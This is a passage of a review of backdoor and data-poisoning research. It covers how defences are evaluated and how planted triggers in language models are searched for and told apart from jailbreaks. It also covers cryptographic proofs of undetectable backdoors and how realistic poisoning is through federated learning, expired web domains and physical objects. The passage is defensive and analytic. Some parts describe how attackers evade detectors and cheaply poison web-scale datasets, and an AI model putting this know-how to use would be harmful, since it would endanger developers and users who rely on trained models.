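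*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent defence that passed its developers' tests. The defence adds a small side branch to an image classifier during training and removes it afterwards. The branch tends to learn the backdoor before the rest of the network does. In the main tests, the attacker can alter the training data but knows nothing else. In three further tests, the attacker knows the defence and the network's architecture but has no control over training. The table shows results for small colour photographs.

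| Attack | ASR before defence | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten published attacks, average | 94.5% | 0.4% | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| Adaptive, aimed at learning speed | 99.99% | 0% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Adaptive, aimed at the side branch | 99.84% | 0.01% | 81.0% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive, aimed at the separation of poisoned and clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% | 75.6% | 90.0% |

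The results are impressive, but the adaptive rows probably overstate how much the defence achieved. Clean accuracy before the defence is unusually low in those rows, and the pre-defence figures appear to come from the network the attacker used to prepare the triggers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the triggers lost much of their effect when training started again from random weights. A fair comparison would need the attack's success rate on an undefended network trained from scratch on the same poisoned data, which they don't report alongside these results. If that rate were only 20%, the defence could have reduced it by at most 20 percentage points.

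The defence also depends on the size of its side branch. With a smaller or larger branch, two of the published attacks succeeded 65 to 86% of the time, compared with about 1% at the chosen size. Zhu and colleagues' rule for matching the branch to the network worked on several other networks, so the chosen size was not just luck. Still, a user who departs from the rule could lose most of the protection even if the attack stays the same.

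Attackers who control training are outside the paper's threat model. Carlini and colleagues advise against saying that such an attacker has defeated the defence, because its developers never claimed it would stop one. Such an attack would still matter to anyone choosing a defence for a model that someone else had trained.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easy one

A defence that stops a sophisticated attack may still fail against a simple one, so an evaluation needs to test both. Skipping the simple attacks would be safe if the defence had stopped every attack available to an informed attacker, since those include the simple ones, but an actual test covers only a few. Suppose that, against some defence, an elaborate adaptive attack succeeds 5% of the time and BadNets succeeds 90% of the time. The informed attacker's best success rate is then at least 90%, because they can use BadNets,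 and the elaborate attack was a poor choice against this defence.

How hard an attack is to detect depends on the defence, because each defence checks for particular signs of a backdoor. A defence that checks for an unusual sign may easily detect an attack that hides the signs most defences check for, yet miss one that uses an ordinary sticker as its trigger.

Abad and colleagues warn against assuming that a defence that stops hard attacks will also stop easy ones. Their example is a published defence that sorts the training data into clusters before training. On CIFAR-100, with default settings, BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, still had an average success rate of 93.8% against it. The example only weakly supports the warning, because the defence did poorly in general. Across all the attacks, the average success rate ranged from 56% at the lowest poison rate to 95% at the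 highest, compared with about 74% for undefended networks across all rates.

Research on adversarial examples has had the same problem. According to Carlini and colleagues, existing attacks defeated many new defences without modification. Testing a defence against fixed attacks is therefore a necessary first step, and it takes little work because the attacks already exist.

### When the defender knows the attack

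Knowledge can also help the defender. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning weakened the backdoors much more when the defender knew the trigger and could include it in the training.

Knowing how an attacker makes poisoned data does not always help the defender, who still has to work out which examples are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that data filters failed to stop their Phantom Transfer attack even when given an exact description of it, although filters of the same kind caught older attacks. A description of the attack helps a filter only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in a way the filter can detect. Otherwise, the defender has to rely on knowing where the data came from, or on examining the model after training.

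## Can a defender find a backdoor by inspecting only the model?

A company that downloads an open model often gets little more than the weights. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and there may be no clean version of the model. The company then can't filter the training data, run CleanGen beside a clean model or give NEEDLE a trigger. But it knows which behaviours it fears, such as a coding agent running malicious commands or a chatbot favouring one politician.

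Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026 to test what a defender can do with only the model. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger, and can't be sure the model has a backdoor. One of their examples is an outside auditor checking a model for hidden loyalty to a particular person.

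A defender who knows the backdoor's behaviour can test a guess at the trigger by adding the string to a set of prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears. The difficulty is that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. For images, Neural Cleanse can run one search per label, gradually adjusting the pixels of a patch, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually.

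### What ToxScreen contains

The roughly 800 models are versions of six open chat models that have 1 to 70 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues gave them backdoors with four objectives: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful messages as safe, make its answers gloomy, or make it negative about one named person. The triggers include single tokens, phrases, groups of phrases that refer to the same politician, and a style of slang. For the fourth objective, the trigger is the named person as a topic.

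The training data contained poisoned examples, the same kinds of request without the trigger and with ordinary answers, and some general instructions. The poison rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the others. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Only the evaluator uses these controls, since the defender in this scenario doesn't have a clean model to compare against.

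Each objective has its own scoring method. A classifier decides whether an answer complies with a harmful request, another language model judges whether an answer is negative, and a program reads the label in the message-labelling task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size.

| Objective | 1 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | 70 billion |
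|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful messages as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Gloomy answers | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Negative about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some of these backdoors barely work, so failing to find their triggers says little about the search method.

### Picking the trigger out of a pool

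The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues listed about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, which came to around 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR).

The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In two of the clearest cases, the trigger that stopped refusals had an ASR of 97% in the 8-billion-weight model and 87% in the 7-billion-weight one. (These are higher than the figures in the table, probably because the ranking used different prompts and scoring.)

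Hughes and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In the 7-billion-weight model that labelled messages, the trigger ranked only 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that kind in that model had an ASR of 100%. In the 4-billion-weight model that was meant to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th, but even the strongest backdoor there reached only 22%. One of the trigger's 14 first places is also worthless as evidence, because almost any string could flip the label of the safety classifier involved.

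A more serious limitation is that the researchers included the planted trigger in the pool of candidates. The test shows that a defender who tried this trigger would often notice that it was unusual, but not that a defender would have tried it.

This gap is easy to close for a single-token trigger. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has a 24% chance of including the trigger, and a defender can test the whole vocabulary with about four times as much work. A five-token phrase from the same vocabulary has 10²⁵ possibilities, so 24,000 guesses would almost certainly miss it. The defender might still find the phrase if some of its tokens activate the backdoor on their own, but Hughes and colleagues don't report a search with the planted trigger left out.

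They also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the beginning or end of the prompt. A real defender would have to try several positions. Some triggers aren't strings. An auditor could work through a list of politicians' names, but listing every style or situation that might set off a backdoor would be much harder. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous triggers may depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and that it is unclear how to recover such triggers.

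### Why gradient search finds something else

A defender with the model's weights can use gradients to find which replacement tokens would make the feared behaviour more likely, and so improve a string step by step. Hughes and colleagues report that three methods of this kind never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The paper gives no table of these results, so it is unclear how close any of the searches came.

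The search can miss the planted trigger because it rewards any string that produces the behaviour, and a chat model has many weaknesses that nobody planted. Even if the planted trigger is the most effective string, a step-by-step search will stop at the first effective string it reaches.

Whether a defender needs to distinguish planted triggers from accidental weaknesses depends on what they want to know. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) treats any trigger with a high ASR as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a model, since a model that misbehaves in response to thousands of strings is unsafe either way. Hughes and colleagues likewise regard a model that is easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. But an investigator who wants to know whether an employee sabotaged the model does need to make the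 distinction.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the behaviour, and looked for triggers that carry meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

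Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference between triggers and jailbreaks in how the model processes them. They start from a measure of how strongly an input engages a behaviour such as refusal,

B = h · d,

where h is the model's internal activity at one layer and d is the direction in that activity associated with refusing. B depends on both the input x and the weights w. The next quantity measures how much a change in the input alters the influence of the weights on B:

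M = ∂²B / ∂w ∂x.

M is a very large matrix, and σ₁ is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a change in the input. When a model refuses a request, B is sensitive to the weights involved in refusing, and σ₁ is large. A trigger should route the computation around those weights, which would make σ₁ smaller. The score for a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

A ratio of 0.2 means the candidate has suppressed four-fifths of the original sensitivity. Hughes and colleagues took the candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and kept only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

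That filter would be valuable because the ranking alone leaves a defender with a long list of false triggers, but it's hard to tell how valuable, since the paper doesn't report what share of them remained. The plot that supports the claim shows each planted trigger as an average over several attacks on models of one size, which could hide individual failures. The cut-off also needs testing on new models, because the paper gives it as 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results.

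The plot also covers only models that contain a backdoor, so it doesn't show how often the filter would leave a suspicious string in a clean model. The filter can pass other strings along with the trigger. In the model whose trigger was one US president's name, the names of two other presidents had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22, so they passed too.

Ordinary test scores also gave a hint that a model had a backdoor. Backdoors changed average scores on four standard tests by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. They fell in models with refusal backdoors and rose in those with the two kinds of negativity. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could watch for such changes. However, they measured them against the matched clean controls, and a defender without a clean control wouldn't know what score to expect.

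Hughes and colleagues also tested whether backdoors occupy a small part of the network, which would make them easier to locate. Removing half of the attention heads, one of the main components of a language model, cut the ASR of refusal backdoors from 21% to 10% and left the models with about 75% of their score on a general-knowledge exam. For the gloomy-answer backdoors, removing half of the components cut the ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar drop in the exam score. They take this as a sign that refusal backdoors are concentrated and the others are not, but the difference is small.

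In a final experiment, the researchers trained backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs, as an attacker might do to leave fewer traces. This mostly prevented refusal backdoors from forming, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. Many of the gloomy-answer backdoors still worked, but the paper doesn't report whether any detector missed them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the constraint helps an attacker avoid detection.

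### When the defender has more to go on

Earlier work gave the defender more help. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers told participants the exact outputs the attacker wanted and asked for the prompts that produced them. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder contest, in which participants had to find a string that made a model comply with any harmful request. The contest used five backdoored versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, each with a different trigger. The organisers used a poison rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong, supplied a model that scored how harmful an answer was, and gave hints a month before the deadline.

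The contest received 12 valid entries. Each entry's score was the sum of its average safety ratings on the five models, so lower scores meant more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best team reached −33.4, which is 91% of the way from the no-trigger score to the planted-trigger score. The runner-up got 84% of the way and the third team 65%, while several teams scored barely better than they would have with no trigger. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and missed another by a single character.

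The best two teams had an advantage that ToxScreen's defender lacks. All five models came from the same base model, and training had changed the internal representations of the trigger tokens by an unusually large amount. The winning team compared the models to cut 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four models and 480 for the fifth. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several such models in practice. The third team did not make this comparison, but it used harmful answers from another poisoned model to guide its search.

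A team could score highly in the contest without finding the planted trigger. For one model, the winning string produced more harmful answers than the trigger and shared no tokens with it. The team found this string using gradients, so it is an early example of the problem in ToxScreen.

A clean model from another source can also help, even if the defender doesn't know which behaviour to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation should not learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those where their internal activity differs most.

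The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by gushing enthusiasm for a series of novels. On prompts with the trigger, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations larger than on ordinary prompts. On prompts that came close to the trigger without containing it, the difference was only 3.7 standard deviations larger, and for two other backdoors it was less than one. These near misses matter because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have no closer prompts in the test set.

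The test has a milder version of ToxScreen's pool problem. A language model wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. This is plausible when the trigger is a popular series of novels, but less so when it is obscure. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and report that the attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it.

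A defence described as "knowledge-free" can still require more than the suspect model. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses this term, and its detector relies on the idea that a model with one backdoor will learn another more easily than a clean model will. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes, but does need a clean model for comparison.

For image classifiers, Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection using a few clean images and queries to the suspect model, without its weights or a reference model. The defender assumes a general type of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter, and repeatedly adjusts a trigger of that type to raise a smoothed version of ASR. The smoothing helps because a small improvement in the trigger changes the model's probabilities before it changes any labels. The method depends on the attacker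 having used a type of trigger that the defender included in the search.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A defender would not have to guess the trigger if they could extract it from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that exploits memorisation, which is language models' ability to repeat parts of their training data word for word. The researchers found that backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

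The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It collects the pieces of text that recur and tests them as possible triggers by looking for three signs of an active backdoor: the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones. It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a detection.

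The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to give one fixed response to the trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring pieces of text or did not score well enough to reach the final ten.

The task was harder when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, because there was no fixed response to look for. The scanner flagged five of six such models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that at least doubled the rate of insecure answers but didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but a fragment of code might have the same effect on a clean model, and the evidence would be stronger if they had shown that it doesn't.

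The scanner often doesn't need the whole trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger. This sensitivity to partial triggers would also help a defender using ToxScreen's ranking to find a phrase from its parts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the behaviour. Their defender knows less than the one in ToxScreen when searching for candidates, but the assumption holds less well for the final check. For insecure code, the scanner used a program that looks for security flaws, which a defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run. The settings for scoring candidates also differed between the two tasks.

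The backdoors were easier to find because each had a fixed trigger and half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed response), which gave the model many chances to memorise them. It is much less clear that a model would repeat any of 250 poisoned documents from its pretraining text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors from fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them.

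Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It notes that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* adds that the scanner is helped when a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact one.

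*From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own triggers.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

These methods all look for traces that a backdoor happens to leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors leave no usable trace if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

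In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes, but it doesn't have the key.

The proof compares the company's classifiers with those that the honest training algorithm would produce. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

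P(the test flags a backdoored classifier) − P(the test flags an honest classifier)

is negligibly far from zero. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that caught 90% of these backdoors would therefore also flag practically 90% of honest classifiers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction, for defenders with different access. If the defender can only query the classifier, the attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if it is, changes its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing some inputs that activate the backdoor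 doesn't help anyone make new ones. This guarantee assumes that the signature scheme is secure, and it doesn't cover a defender who reads the weights.

ToxScreen's defender has the weights, so the other construction is the relevant one. It applies to the random Fourier features algorithm, which draws a large set of random features and then learns how to combine them. The attacker uses the correct algorithm and training data, but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random. Even a defender who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't efficiently tell the difference. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, an assumption supported by the hardness of well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer relies on the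 difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

A defender may still be able to disable an undetectable backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, although this takes a lot of computation and prevents the company from contributing its own expertise. It could also add noise to every application, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less promising. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive it, but leave open whether backdoors hidden even from a defender who has the weights can too.

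### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. The attacker changes a function so that its output is different on one input, the trigger, but the same on almost all other inputs. The defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, not judge the function in advance. A defence is possible because the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

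If computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can win depends essentially on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how many different patterns the class can fit. The defender can win if the attacker's change affects a small enough share of inputs, and that share must be smaller for more flexible classes. When computing time is limited, a defender can efficiently protect any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, as well as some classes that no algorithm can learn efficiently. But for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, under cryptographic assumptions that include secure obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how it was built.

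### What the theorems don't cover

The impossibility results apply to attackers who can construct the function or choose the randomness used in training. They do not show that a backdoor planted with ordinary poisoned data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because Spectral Signatures can find traces of it. The results also do not prove that an attacker could hide a backdoor this way in a large language model, which has a different structure and a much more complicated training process.

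The results that favour the defender don't settle the ordinary case either. Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with the proof that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct a poisoned backdoor's rule. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. But ToxScreen's defender starts with no labelled examples of the trigger, and the whole difficulty is finding the first one.

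General bounds based on the VC dimension are also of little practical use for large networks, because these networks are so flexible. Most defenders don't need to reconstruct a rule anyway. A company can protect itself by rejecting a suspicious download without learning what the trigger was. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger and removing the behaviour, and his theorem covers none of these other three tasks.

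## Do the results hold under realistic limits on the attacker?

Researchers usually choose the network, data and training method to suit their experiment, whereas real attackers have to accept whatever the victim uses. Real attackers also have to get poisoned examples into the training data and then get an input containing the trigger to the trained model. An attack that works well in a paper can fail because of any of these requirements, but a more realistic test sometimes makes the threat look larger.

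### Changing the conditions of the test

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) re-created the original tests of two clean-label backdoors for image classifiers and two poisoning attacks that use no trigger, then changed one condition at a time. They ran most tests 100 times with randomly chosen images, because earlier papers had often relied on a few hand-picked classes or as few as ten trials. The table gives the success rates of the two backdoors.

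| Change from the original test | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% |
| Training images normalised, flipped and cropped | 1% | 11% |
| A more widely used network (ResNet-18) | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller alterations to the poisoned images | 10% | 59% |
| Network pre-trained on a different dataset | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker does not know the architecture | 86% (as in the original test) | 2% |

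Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, as most developers already do, almost eliminated both backdoors. One likely reason is that the clean-label trigger was a patch of nine pixels in a corner, which cropping would often cut off. The last row overstates the value of knowing the architecture, because the victim there was also a ResNet-18, against which the hidden-trigger backdoor reached only 18% anyway.

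The attacks were just as sensitive to details unrelated to realism. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the other attack's patch, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

They then built a benchmark that fixed the datasets, networks and patch size and limited how much the attacker could alter each image. Neither backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time in any of the benchmark's six settings. But a newer attack without a trigger, which tries to get one chosen image misclassified, succeeded 85% of the time on one dataset and 100% on another when the attacker had the part of the victim's network that extracts features. Without that part, the rate was about 10%.

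The low scores therefore apply to two early attacks, not to data poisoning in general. The more recent attack in *The Eminence in Shadow* did far better without knowledge of the architecture, though its developers designed the tests.

### Training shared between many devices

In federated learning, many parties train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it for a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the phones, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights, called an update. In the most common version,

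new model = old model + weighted average of the updates.

An attacker who controls some of the clients can poison their data or send back malicious updates.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks on photographs, handwriting, film reviews, news articles, hospital records and shopping histories, though they ran only four of the attacks on the text and the records. They simulated 100 clients and let the attacker control between 1% and 10% of them. The server picked ten clients at random in each round. In an idealised setting, the clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In a practical setting, all of these varied, and some updates never reached the server.

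In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, three of the four attacks on hospital records were weak however many clients the attacker controlled; only EdgeCase remained effective. On shopping histories, one attack worked well at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that proportion, which would have exposed the attack. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

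Controlling more clients did not reliably help the attacker, and the attack success rate could vary widely from round to round. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged it over the last tenth of training, since a single measurement at the end might fall on an unusually good or bad round.

They attribute the weaker results partly to the random selection of clients, because earlier papers often let attackers take part in every round. But they define their two settings only by the clients' data, devices and connections, and don't state whether attackers took part more often in the idealised runs. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much random selection matters.

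One of their calculations also makes random selection look like a tighter limit than it is. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, a client has a 0.001% chance of being selected five rounds in a row. That is correct for one client and five particular rounds, but an attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one selected in 67% of rounds, and in all five rounds of a given run about 13% of the time.

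Even 1% of clients may be far more than a real attacker could control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks meant to make the whole model less accurate. Some earlier papers assumed that the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters their updates.

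At about $25 each, enough phones to make up 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, and enough to make up a quarter would cost over $6 billion. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share more cheaply, but would probably also control the server and so have no need for malicious clients.

Within these limits, poisoned data lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on three datasets, even without a defence. Malicious updates lowered it by about four to ten points. With simple defences, such as shrinking any unusually large update, even an attacker who controlled 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

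| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | lower accuracy on all inputs | plant a backdoor |
| Realistic share of malicious clients | at most 0.1% or 0.01%, depending on the attack | 1% to 10% |
| Simulated clients | 1,000 to 34,000 | 100 |
| Defences tested | none, and several simple ones | none |
| Conclusion | cheap defences are enough in practice | some backdoors remain a real threat |

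Both studies find that idealised tests exaggerate the danger, and their conclusions, though different, are compatible. Honest updates counteract an attack on overall accuracy, but may do little against a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears in honest data. This may be why EdgeCase, which targets rare inputs, still worked on hospital records.

Neither study tested backdoors planted by 0.01% of clients against simple defences, which is the test that the maker of a keyboard app would most need. Simple defences also protect only the systems that use them, and 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list include no defence against poisoning.

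### Getting into the training data

Most companies train on their own computers, so an outsider has to reach the data by another route. One obstacle is that public data comes from many sources. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten kinds of animal and vehicle and looked at the first 100 results for each. For each kind, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of those images. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, someone who controlled a tenth of one class would control only 0.01% of the images.

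Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could cheaply buy control of a small part of a large training dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the websites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can change the images users download from it. For LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of them, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

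To find out whether anyone would have received poisoned images, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domain names for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, which misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. That attack had no trigger, so it is stronger evidence that attackers can access the data than that they can plant a backdoor.

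Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic copies of the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a copy before anyone removed them. They made no such edits, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

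Six of the image datasets now include digital fingerprints of the original images, so that a downloader can reject any that have changed. This stops the attack, but it also rejects harmless changes, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of the available images. Text gathered from the whole web has no trusted original to compare with, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for a simple backdoor.

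Poisoned public data threatens only developers who use it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023 about access to their systems. About 72% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said outsiders could. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs. An attacker who presents the trigger personally would need both.

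The survey compares this with 32 papers on backdoors, in 20 of which the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and no attacker could alter all of the public data. However, a closed dataset can still contain public material. Among respondents who kept outsiders away from their data, 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources.

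These figures don't represent the whole industry. The researchers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and a third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. The results are weak evidence about the few companies that train the largest language models, whose models are trained on a lot of public web text.

### Putting the trigger in front of the model

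Some triggers that work on image files are useless against a camera. Dawson and colleagues point out that an attacker can't add a faint, precise pattern to everything a real sensor records. For a camera, the trigger usually has to be an object.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as backdoor triggers for face-recognition networks: coloured stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without these objects, and trained three kinds of network on data in which a quarter of the photographs were poisoned.

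Attacks using six of the objects succeeded 94 to 100% of the time, except with white tape on one network, where the rate was 81%. Attacks using earrings succeeded only 58 to 85% of the time, and they lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs to between 63% and 92%, compared with at least 99% for clean networks. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the centre of the face, so they give little weight to objects at its edge.

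A quarter of the training data is more than most real attackers could alter, but with only ten people in the dataset, it came to about 140 photographs. Wenger and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had pictures of everyone in the dataset wearing the object, but the attack still worked when the attacker could poison the photographs of only some people. The attacker didn't need the real object during training, since networks trained on photographs with the object pasted in digitally also responded when someone wore the real one.

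This may not be true of other tasks. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks that used digital triggers worked poorly in the physical world against object detectors, which locate things such as traffic signs in a scene.

The need for a physical object can also help the defender, because a person can wear only a limited range of objects without attracting attention. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to identify such triggers in a backdoored network. The right object, such as a red hat or green sunglasses, was among their method's top five candidates 74% of the time. Brute force achieved 56%, a rate it could not approach if the trigger were a five-token phrase in a language model.

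### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Researchers have planted many backdoors in models and data that they controlled. Confirming an attack would require evidence that someone planted a trigger-based backdoor in a deployed model and used it.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They found one in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but up to 183 million of its images had changed since its release, and they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million websites involved. They also looked only for attackers who buy expired domain names, so they would have missed anyone who poisoned their own web pages or edited a model's weights.

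None of the other reports describes a confirmed use of a trigger-based backdoor against a deployed model. The practitioner survey mentions earlier reports of data poisoning at companies, but poisoning can make a model less accurate without adding a backdoor. The intern accused of sabotaging a model's training allegedly did so by changing code, which doesn't require a trigger. Microsoft's weight-editing attack is only a demonstration.

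Model files that carry malicious code are a separate problem from backdoored networks. Some file formats can run code when a user loads the model, so an attacker can use them to deliver ordinary malware. That code runs regardless of what the network has learned and needs no trigger in the model's input. Finding such a file on a model-sharing site is evidence that attackers use the site, but not that they have planted a backdoor in a neural network.

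### When realism raises the estimate

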